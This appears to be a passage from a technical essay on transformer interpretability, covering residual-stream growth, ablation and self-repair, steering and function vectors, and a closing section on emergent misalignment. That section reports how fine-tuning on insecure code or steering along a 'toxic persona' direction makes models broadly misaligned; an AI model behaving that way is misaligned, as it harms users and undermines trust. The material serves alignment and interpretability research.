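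Gahtan and colleagues, who warn against reading similar layers as unused ones, measured the similarity in sixteen models. Suppose every layer writes a vector of the same size, unrelated to all the earlier ones. Their similarity score between the stream after layer ℓ and the stream after a later layer m is then ℓ/m. The streams after layers 70 and 80 would be 87.5% similar although the ten layers between them wrote something entirely new. Gahtan and colleagues turn such similarities into a count of distinct states, and under this assumption a network of L layers has

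2L / (L + 1)

distinct states, which is always less than 2.

Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 20–44% below even that, mainly because their layers' writes resembled one another, so real layers are partly redundant.

### Growth of the residual stream

The residual stream is a vector that usually gets longer as layers add to it. If ℓ writes each have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length √ℓ. A new write of length 1, at right angles to a stream of length N, turns the stream by arctan(1/N), which is about 27 degrees after 4 such layers and 7 degrees after 64. The next layer rescales the stream before reading it, so its input depends mostly on the stream's direction, and a late write changes that input much less than an early one. To turn the stream as far after 64 layers as after 4, a write has to be four times as long.

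Growth of the residual stream affects what later layers read more than it affects the final ranking of tokens. The final rescaling divides all contributions to the logits by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. A vector written at layer 4 and the same vector written at layer 64 have equal direct effects if nothing removes them, but the layers just after layer 4 read the early one while it is a large part of the stream. A late circuit therefore needs a stronger write to act through other components, but if it writes directly toward a token, it competes only with other writes along that direction.

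Trained networks partly compensate for the stream's growth. Lad and colleagues found that the length of feed-forward writes increased with depth and peaked in the final layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew faster than the writes. They suggest this is because weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers usually use in training, discourages late layers from writing more strongly. Training can still enlarge the write of a useful late circuit despite this penalty.

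### Attention residuals

The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI treats this growth as a flaw in the architecture. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), they argue that the plain sum gives every earlier layer the same weight, so the stream grows with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution, making it a smaller share of the total. Late layers then have to learn larger and larger outputs to remain influential. This dilution does not depend on counting paths.

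Another complaint is that a layer can't choose which earlier outputs to read. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which can't read layer 3's output unless that information survives every addition in between. This complaint is somewhat too strong, because a head can pick out an early output that still has its own direction, as happens in the induction circuit.

The Kimi Team replaces the sum with a learned weighted average. The input to layer l becomes

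hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(wₗ · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(wₗ · norm(vⱼ))

Here v₀ is the embedding, vᵢ is the output of layer i, wₗ is a vector that layer l learns, and norm rescales each v before it is compared with wₗ. The better an output matches wₗ, the more weight it gets, and the weights add up to 1. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that this method mixes earlier outputs for the same token, whereas ordinary attention connects positions in a text. Every wₗ starts at zero, so training begins with an equal average.

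*Depth Memory* (2026) notes that storing every earlier write takes extra memory when the model runs. The version that uses less memory adds up writes as usual within groups of layers and applies the learned weights to the group totals. The Kimi Team trained this grouped version with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and an otherwise identical model with the plain sum. The layers' outputs grew steadily with depth in the plain model, while in the grouped one the growth restarted with each group and stayed bounded.

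In a separate comparison of smaller models, the new design reached the error of a plain model trained with 25% more computation. The larger pair differed most on some harder tests:

| Benchmark | Plain sum | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | 81.7 | 82.4 |
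| MMLU-Pro | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The Kimi Team says this pattern is consistent with the idea that multi-step tasks gain most when later layers can retrieve particular earlier results. The gain of 0.7 points on GSM8K fits that idea poorly, because deleting layers hurts GSM8K scores so much. Better evidence comes from 25 pairs of small networks of different shapes, all trained with the same amount of computation. The best network with the learned weighting was deeper and narrower than the best one with the plain sum, so the new design seems to make more use of additional layers.

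In this design, each layer still reads from all the earlier ones, so an unraveled network of n layers still has 2ⁿ paths. The weights along each path now vary with the input, however, which changes how a single circuit influences later layers. The 48-billion-parameter model has ten sources by its final layer, nine groups and the embedding. If they all match a layer's vector equally well, each gets a weight of 10%. If one source's match score is 4 higher than the others', that source gets 86%, and if it is 4 lower, it gets 0.2%. One group's writes could thus make up most of a later layer's input on some texts and almost none of it on others. The Kimi Team measured the weights in a smaller model and found that, averaged over tokens, they favored the most recent layer, with some weight on the embedding and occasionally on a distant layer. Such averages could hide a rare input on which one distant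 source dominates.

The comparison rescales the vectors, so a component cannot gain weight just by writing a longer one, but a longer vector still contributes more to the weighted average. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopts the grouped version for another large model and adds a learned scale to the rescaling. This scale can let the size of the writes affect the weights again, but the developers kept it because it improved performance.

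## Ablating single heads and layers in language models

Deleting a whole layer shows how much a model loses, but a smaller intervention can also show which later components respond. Researchers have removed single attention heads, or just the attention part of one layer, and then measured the output of each later component. Later components often partly compensated for the removal.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

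In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

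They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Four "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject, here John) then write a signal that turns later heads' attention away from the repeated name. Three "name mover heads" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the last position, which raises its logit. Two "negative name mover heads" also attend to the remaining name but lower its logit.

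To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves information about grammar but not about which name is right. The lead fell by only 5%. Other heads now contributed more, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them "backup name mover heads". Four of these behaved much like the originals, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly attended to the repeated name. The negative heads also worked less strongly against the right answer, and one began to support it.

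The eight backups do not account for all the redundancy. Removing any single feed-forward layer after the first still left the model able to do the task well, but removing all of them made the task impossible. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the whole model and compared the leads. For some sets of heads the leads differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so the circuit does not reliably predict what the damaged model does.

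Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much depends on the backups. In their runs the lead was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also proved that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing. These measurements include a component's output, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore scored each head by how much its importance grows once the name movers are gone:

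growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers − effect of removing it from the intact model

This score reached 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads, causing similar damage, recovery fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

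### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2.

Their model is from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They ablated the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 other prompts. With this method, called resample ablation, later layers receive a realistic value instead of zeros.

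McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, both using the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They found the direct effect by passing the layer's output through the unembedding with the rescaling factor fixed, and the total effect by ablating the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need.

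To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation and added up the changes in the later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

In their examples, attention layer 20, a little further on, contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers barely changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical beast that grows new heads when it loses one. Many late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less.

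Across all the prompts, the results depended on the depth of the ablated layer. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, although early layers have almost no direct effect. Very late layers have few layers after them that could compensate. Compensation was most regular in between, and at layer 23 it explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. This figure measures how predictable the response was, while the slope of the fitted line gives its size. The slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the network restored about 70% of the lost logit.

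In earlier layers, much of the compensation came from attention, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from feed-forward layers that had been suppressing the leading token and now suppressed it less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and attributes the backup behavior it could test in GPT-2 Small's circuit to counterweights, components that already oppose others in the intact model.

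McGrath and colleagues find the effect puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so protecting against that would seem to waste weights. They conjecture, but did not test, that training occasionally breaks a component and so favors networks that tolerate the damage.

### Erasure and self-repair in a toy model

A network can survive an ablation unchanged for very different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that writes x and a later one that reads x and adds f:

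y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, and in the intact network x equals u. Ablation sets x to 0. They give two choices of f for which this makes no difference to y:

- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Let u be 4. Under erasure, the intact network computes 4 − 4 = 0 and the ablated one computes 0 + 0 = 0. Under self-repair, the intact network computes 4 + 0 = 4 and the ablated one computes 0 + 4 = 4. In both cases the component has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 0, so the ablation result alone does not show whether the component contributed nothing to the intact network's output or supplied all of it.

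Real networks lie between these extremes, and the same network can contain both mechanisms. In the Chinchilla model, the response at layer 23 looks mostly like partial erasure, while the growth of attention layer 20 after an ablation looks like the toy model's self-repair.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests, and removing the attention of a whole layer is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

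self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. They also used resample ablation. Because the substituted output comes from unrelated text, it usually does nothing for the correct token, so ΔDE is roughly the head's original direct effect with a minus sign.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up for 60% of the head's direct effect. If the logit had fallen by 0.7 instead, the self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call that case downstream breakage, because later components that relied on the head work worse without it.

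They ran this test on every head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over one million tokens of its training text. For many heads, removal hurt the model less than the head's direct effect would suggest, and the same was true in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because a single head matters for few tokens, they also tested each head on only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed repair on those tokens too.

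The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head with a large direct effect still lowered the logit on average. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. In Rushing and Nanda's plots of 5,000 individual tokens for particular heads of Pythia-410M, the network restored far less than the head's contribution on some tokens. On others it restored more than the full contribution, so the model did better without the head. For at least one head with substantial direct effects, there was no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and the change in the logit when it was removed. The 70% found in Chinchilla is likewise an average over prompts of one type. Such averages give little basis for predicting how a network would respond to losing a circuit on an unfamiliar input.

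### Repair through normalization

Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so only the final layer normalization comes after the last layer's heads, and the repair must come from there.

Let r be the final stream, L the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit, and S the factor by which layer normalization divides the stream, which is proportional to the stream's length. The logit in the intact run is

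logit = (r · L) / S

Ablating the head changes its write by ΔH, which changes the stream to r + ΔH and the factor to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r · L) / S′ + (ΔH · L) / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor, is ΔDE = (ΔH · L) / S. Substituting this and subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the ablation shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term is positive for a positive logit, so the other components' contributions are amplified. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so normalization has repaired 0.19 without any change in what the other components write.

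Ablating a head that strongly supports the correct token tends to shorten the residual stream, because such a head usually writes in the same direction as much of the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scaling factor shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, on 99% when they replaced the head's output with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

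Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. For the head in the example, that would be 0.15, or half of the 0.3 that the network restored. To get a stable figure, they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each token's value between 0 and 100%. This capped average would also be 30% if normalization fully restored the loss on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest. They acknowledge this and treat the number as a rough indication.

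This type of repair has less effect on which token the model chooses. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and a rival has 8. Without rescaling, the ablation would lower the correct token's logit to 9.5 and its lead from 2 to 1.5. With rescaling, the two logits are 9.69 and 8.16, so the lead is 1.53. Normalization restores 0.19 to the correct token's logit but only 0.03 to its lead. Measuring a single logit can therefore show much more repair than measuring the difference between two answers.

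### Neurons that stop erasing

Another part of the repair comes from components that were cancelling some of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula counts 0.7x as repaired. They call this anti-erasure.

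*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's logit when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. This curbs naive copying and makes the model's probabilities more accurate. The head is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found. When the heads that copy a name are removed, it has nothing to suppress. This mechanism explains 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

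Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in individual neurons of the last feed-forward layer. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer, yet after they ablated one head, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The strongest repairing neurons mostly lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons for more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so removing a fixed set of neurons would not disable the repair.

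These neurons are only part of the response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons changed by small amounts that largely canceled out. They thus saw a few strong reactions to the missing write and many weak ones in both directions, rather than many independent contributions that carried on as before.

### Repair as a side effect of refinement

Repair would be less surprising if language models refine a shared estimate from layer to layer, as the blocks of image networks seem to do. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis. On this account, an early component writes a signal that some job, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first suitable head does the job and probably writes a signal that it is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. A "backup" head would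 then be an ordinary head that usually comes after the job is already done.

Several observations support this. On general text, some backup name movers copy names even when nothing has been ablated. They also start copying names in the original task if they receive the stream that the main name movers normally read. In another test, Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the stream it reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then wrote less toward the correct token, and the reduction grew as they multiplied the added output by 1, 3 and 5. Other heads wrote more in response to their own output, and some responded in both ways, so a signal that the task is complete is at most part of the explanation.

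Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda noticed that the heads of the induction circuit don't seem to be repaired, though they describe this as anecdotal. They also say that circuits of several dependent steps, such as the one that includes the S-inhibition heads, are not easily repeated across layers. If this is right, models may have spare heads for jobs that one head can do but few for longer computations. Removing an optimizing circuit that compares candidates over several layers would then probably do more visible damage than removing a name mover.

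### Repair in larger models

If a network's size protected it from the loss of any one part, larger models should compensate better. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite on the task about Mary and John. They tested six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which had learned from the same data in the same order. In each model they zeroed or weakened heads that retrieve the right name until these heads' direct contribution to the lead had fallen by about 0.8. They then split the effect on the output into parts:

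fall in lead = lost direct contribution − release of suppression − backup response − change in normalization

Release of suppression is how much less the heads that normally lower the right name's logit do so after the ablation. In a separate test, the researchers froze these heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs to see how large the fall would be if the heads could not respond.

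| Parameters | Lost direct contribution | Fall in lead | Share repaired | Fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better after the damage than before it, while the two largest made up for only about a third of the loss. This is partly because the smaller models had more suppression to release, about 25% of the lead at 410 million parameters compared with about 5% at 12 billion. The remaining heads also restored less in the larger models, possibly because their changes partly canceled, though Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. The last column shows that the larger models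 would still have lost more without these responses.

The 12-billion-parameter model repaired less of a comparable loss than the smallest model, even though it has 389 heads that qualify as retrieving names and the smallest has 98. This goes against the idea that having more components makes a loss easier to repair. But Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the loss, not the number of heads removed, so one head may still contribute less in a larger model. That would fit Lad and colleagues' finding that deeper models lose less when one layer is deleted. The comparison covers only one task, with sentences built from templates, and one trained model of each size.

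### Small ablation effects and large influence

A small ablation effect doesn't settle how much influence a head has. Suppose that removing the head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit from 10 to 9.8. An erasing component, a backup or normalization could each account for the 0.3 difference between the direct effect and the drop. In the table, the erasing component always removes 60% of what the head writes, the backup writes only when the head's contribution is absent, and the normalization factor moves by the same amount up or down.

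| Source of the 0.3 | Logit in the intact model | Head ablated | Head's write doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing component | 10 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Backup | 10 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Normalization | 10 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.2 in each case, but doubling what the head writes raises it by 0.5 when a backup made the repair and by only 0.2 when an erasing component did. With normalization, the logit also rises by only 0.2, but its lead over a competing token with a logit of 8 grows by 0.4 because that token's logit shrinks. An ablation result therefore doesn't determine how far the head could move the output by writing more.

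The small loss doesn't determine what the head contributes in the intact model either. If a backup made the repair, the head supplied the full 0.5 before the ablation and the backup supplied nothing. The small loss is then no evidence for dilution, because the dilution claim relies on other paths that contribute at the same time as the circuit, and a backup starts writing only after the ablation. If an erasing component made the repair, the head's net contribution was only 0.2. That would limit its influence, but the cause would be one later component opposing it rather than the presence of many paths.

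McGrath and colleagues even warn that ablating a more important component is more likely to cause little visible damage. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about using ablations to find circuits, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. To reduce misleading results, they recommend not using zeros as the replacement, freezing the normalization factor, or changing only chosen paths out of a component. These precautions give a better estimate of what a component normally does, but the ablations still measure the effect of removing it.

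Direct effects suggest that a head's normal output can sometimes matter a great deal. Rushing and Nanda say that a head's direct effect on a token is often significant when it is above 1, and that it rarely reaches 4. With the other logits unchanged, a logit increase of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55. Most heads contribute very little to most tokens, so an average over all heads would look like dilution even if a few heads determined some predictions.

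Wang and colleagues also tested sufficiency in GPT-2 Small. They took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles ("Mary gave a drink to") and copied them into the run on the original sentences, letting all later heads respond. The right name's lead over the repeated name fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the repeated name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. The later heads that had almost fully compensated for the loss of the three name movers did not correct this error. The changed signal made the name movers attend to the wrong name and copy it.

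## Changing behavior through a single write

Copying the outputs of four heads from GPT-2 Small's run on one sentence into its run on another reversed the model's choice of name. Other experiments have changed a model's behavior by adding one vector to the residual stream or using one direction in it. Whether such a write decides the output depends on how far ahead the competing option already is, how large the write is along the direction that separates the options, and how much of it later components cancel.

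Suppose a model is choosing between outputs A and B, and B leads by g logits. A circuit writes w logits toward A, and later components cancel a share c of that. If we ignore all other outputs, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(g − (1 − c)w))

With a lead of 3 logits for B, this gives:

| Write toward A | Share canceled | A's lead over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | −3 | 5% |
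| +5 | none | +2 | 88% |
| +5 | 50% | −0.5 | 38% |
| +5 | 70% | −1.5 | 18% |
| +10 | 70% | 0 | 50% |

A write of 5 changes the model's behavior only if later components cancel less than 40% of it. The 70% in the table matches the share of an ablated contribution that the middle layers of the Chinchilla model restored, but that result can't be used to estimate cancellation here, because backups that replace a missing write need not oppose a stronger one.

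Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured a similar case in a real model in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added vectors for concepts such as "dust" to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "YES". Their strongest injection at the first layer narrowed this gap by 3.19, which raised the probability of "YES" rather than "NO" from about 2% to 32%. The injection shifted the logits toward "YES" by almost exactly the same amount on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the model wasn't reporting the injection. Averaged over five strengths, the shift toward "YES" was 1.65 at the first layer, 0.49 at layer 4 and slightly negative from layer 8 on.

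### Function vectors

A write can also select which computation the later layers carry out. After reading pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a language model will usually complete a new pair in the same way. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about the task the examples demonstrate. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. Then they ran the model on prompts with the example answers shuffled, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

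They summed the average outputs of the most effective heads and called the result a function vector. They added this vector once, at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | Heads used | No examples in the prompt | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
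| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 10 of 448 | 5.5%, 57.5% | 39.1%, 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7%, 57.1% | 32.5%, 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2%, 83.8% | 52.3%, 96.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word x, means", GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

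The vector can't contain the answer, because the answer depends on the word in the prompt. Its effect also drops sharply when it is added in the late layers, which suggests that later layers compute the answer. A circuit that writes in such a direction can control the output with little computation of its own, since the rest of the network identifies the word and computes its antonym once the task is set. An optimizing circuit could similarly have a large effect by choosing among things the network can already do.

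### Injected and natural sizes

Experimenters usually choose the strength of a steering vector by trial and error, so it may be stronger than anything the network itself writes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the two sizes. They built function vectors for two tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating from English to Spanish in Llama. For each test prompt, they measured how much the stream at the chosen layer normally differs between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples.

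| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the natural change (median) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after shrinking it to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying in the natural stream at that layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The effects are shares of the effect of replacing the residual stream at the last token with its value from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. Because that replacement includes the final layer, it practically supplies the right output. It gives a scale for comparing effect sizes but doesn't show how the network normally produces that output.

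Shih and colleagues multiplied the summed head outputs by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama to get vectors that worked well. Without those multipliers, the vectors would still be roughly 5 times the natural change in Qwen and 3 times in Llama. Part of the reason may be that the heads normally write at several layers, whereas the experiment adds their whole sum at one early layer.

The oversized vector's effect was more specific in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or pushed the other way. In Qwen, three vectors built from other prompts or another task worked at least as well as the right one, and a random vector had about a third of its effect. Shih and colleagues then added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again further on. The effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, though it should have survived if the vector had set off a computation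 that continued without it. These results are strong evidence that a successful steering vector need not resemble anything the model does. But the size comparison covered only one layer and one task per model, so 77 and 26 can't be treated as typical values for steering.

The same researchers also found a write of ordinary size that did redirect a computation. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token that records this bit, they shifted the stream by the average difference between its activations for the bit's two values, within a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the printed text unchanged. The models then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits of the same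 rank had this effect in about 2% of cases.

The effect needed only one or two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. Under one set of rules, a single attention connection carried 94% of the effect, while under the other no single component carried more than 24%. Function vectors steered the same task with similar success (64% on new examples), but their write was 2.2 times as long and lay mostly outside the subspace.

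I think a trained circuit is more like the edited bit than like a vector added by an experimenter. Training had taught these models both to write the bit and to read it, so a small change in the right place was enough. A circuit that training built because it was useful must also write in a form that later components already read, whereas an experimenter's vector often has to be large to make up for a poor fit. But the evidence comes from artificial tasks with explicit training on intermediate states, and a circuit for comparing actions might pass on its result less cleanly.

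### Very large writes that networks make themselves

Trained networks sometimes produce enormous values on their own. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream can be 100,000 times as large as others. In LLaMA2-7B, they always appear in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma-3 they exceed 65,536, the upper limit of a common number format, and make the model numerically unstable.

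These values hardly change with the input. They act as constant offsets that make later heads attend to the tokens where they occur, and they are essential to the models. They show that a network can make a very large write, but they aren't an example of such a write choosing between outputs.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single number in the input to one feed-forward layer determines whether massive activations appear. Once this number is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the layer's output approaches a mixture of a few fixed columns of its weight matrix, and those columns have the shape of a massive activation. So training can build a switch that stays off on most tokens and produces a huge write on a few. An optimizing circuit with such a switch on its output would be hard to find by averaging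 over ordinary text.

A network can also depend on a single weight, called a "super weight", without which it breaks down. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the original deletion experiments and confirmed such weights in two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The phenomenon was not universal, and zeroing weights chosen only for being the largest had no such effect, so size alone doesn't identify super weights. They are an exception to the idea that redundancy protects a network from the loss of any one part. But deleting a weight, like deleting the first layer, tests whether the model depends on it, and doesn't show that the weight steers the model's behavior.

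### One direction and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined this effect in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the residual stream into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper's "toxic persona" direction worked best for steering the original model toward misalignment. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

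*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Steering along a single direction made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering also brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of misaligned answers. The 62% is the maximum from a search over directions and strengths, so it shows how much steering the residual stream can change behavior, not the effect of a typical direction.

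Fine-tuning can produce the same effect through the weights. A rank-one change replaces a weight matrix W by W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an input x, the layer's output then changes by

(v · x) u

The input determines only the size and sign of the change, which always lies along u. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with changes of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Broad misalignment was highest at rank 1 and fell almost to zero as the rank rose. The suggested explanation is that a rank-one change has too little freedom to build a new circuit for writing insecure code, so it amplifies a direction for misaligned personas that the model already had, which also helps with insecure code. With more freedom, fine-tuning can build the narrow skill without amplifying that direction. The pattern also depends on model size,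 so it shouldn't be read as a general law about rank.

If this explanation is right, one direction has broad effects for the same reason that a function vector does. Much of the network already supports the bad behavior. The write only selects that behavior, which the fine-tuned layers don't contain themselves.

The network's own heads contribute to this direction, which makes the evidence more relevant than evidence from injected vectors alone. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) inserted the outputs of heads from fine-tuned models into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. A large contribution to the direction doesn't guarantee a large effect on behavior, and the paper tests the two separately.

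### Writing where many components read

How far a write reaches also depends on how many later components respond to its direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of directions in Claude models that unusually many components respond to. They started from the matrix of derivatives of the final stream with respect to an earlier one, which expands exactly into a sum over paths. They averaged it over a thousand prompts and over pairs of positions:

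J = E[∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ, position t)], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" vector to the stream makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later. About 25 of these vectors are noticeably active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the stream's variance. The researchers call this part of the stream the J-space. Anthropic also describes the J-space patterns as smaller than the model's other representations.

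To test what the J-space does, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of two of its vectors the stream contained and swapped the amounts. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Over 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same method also worked on prompts that used one concept in different ways. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen such uses of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present.

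In another test, they built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the J-space, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside held 10–15% of the variance, and exchanging only that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented the exchange from changing the J-space later in the network. A representation's share of the stream is therefore a poor guide to its influence, which undermines the dilution claim because that claim infers a small influence from a small share.

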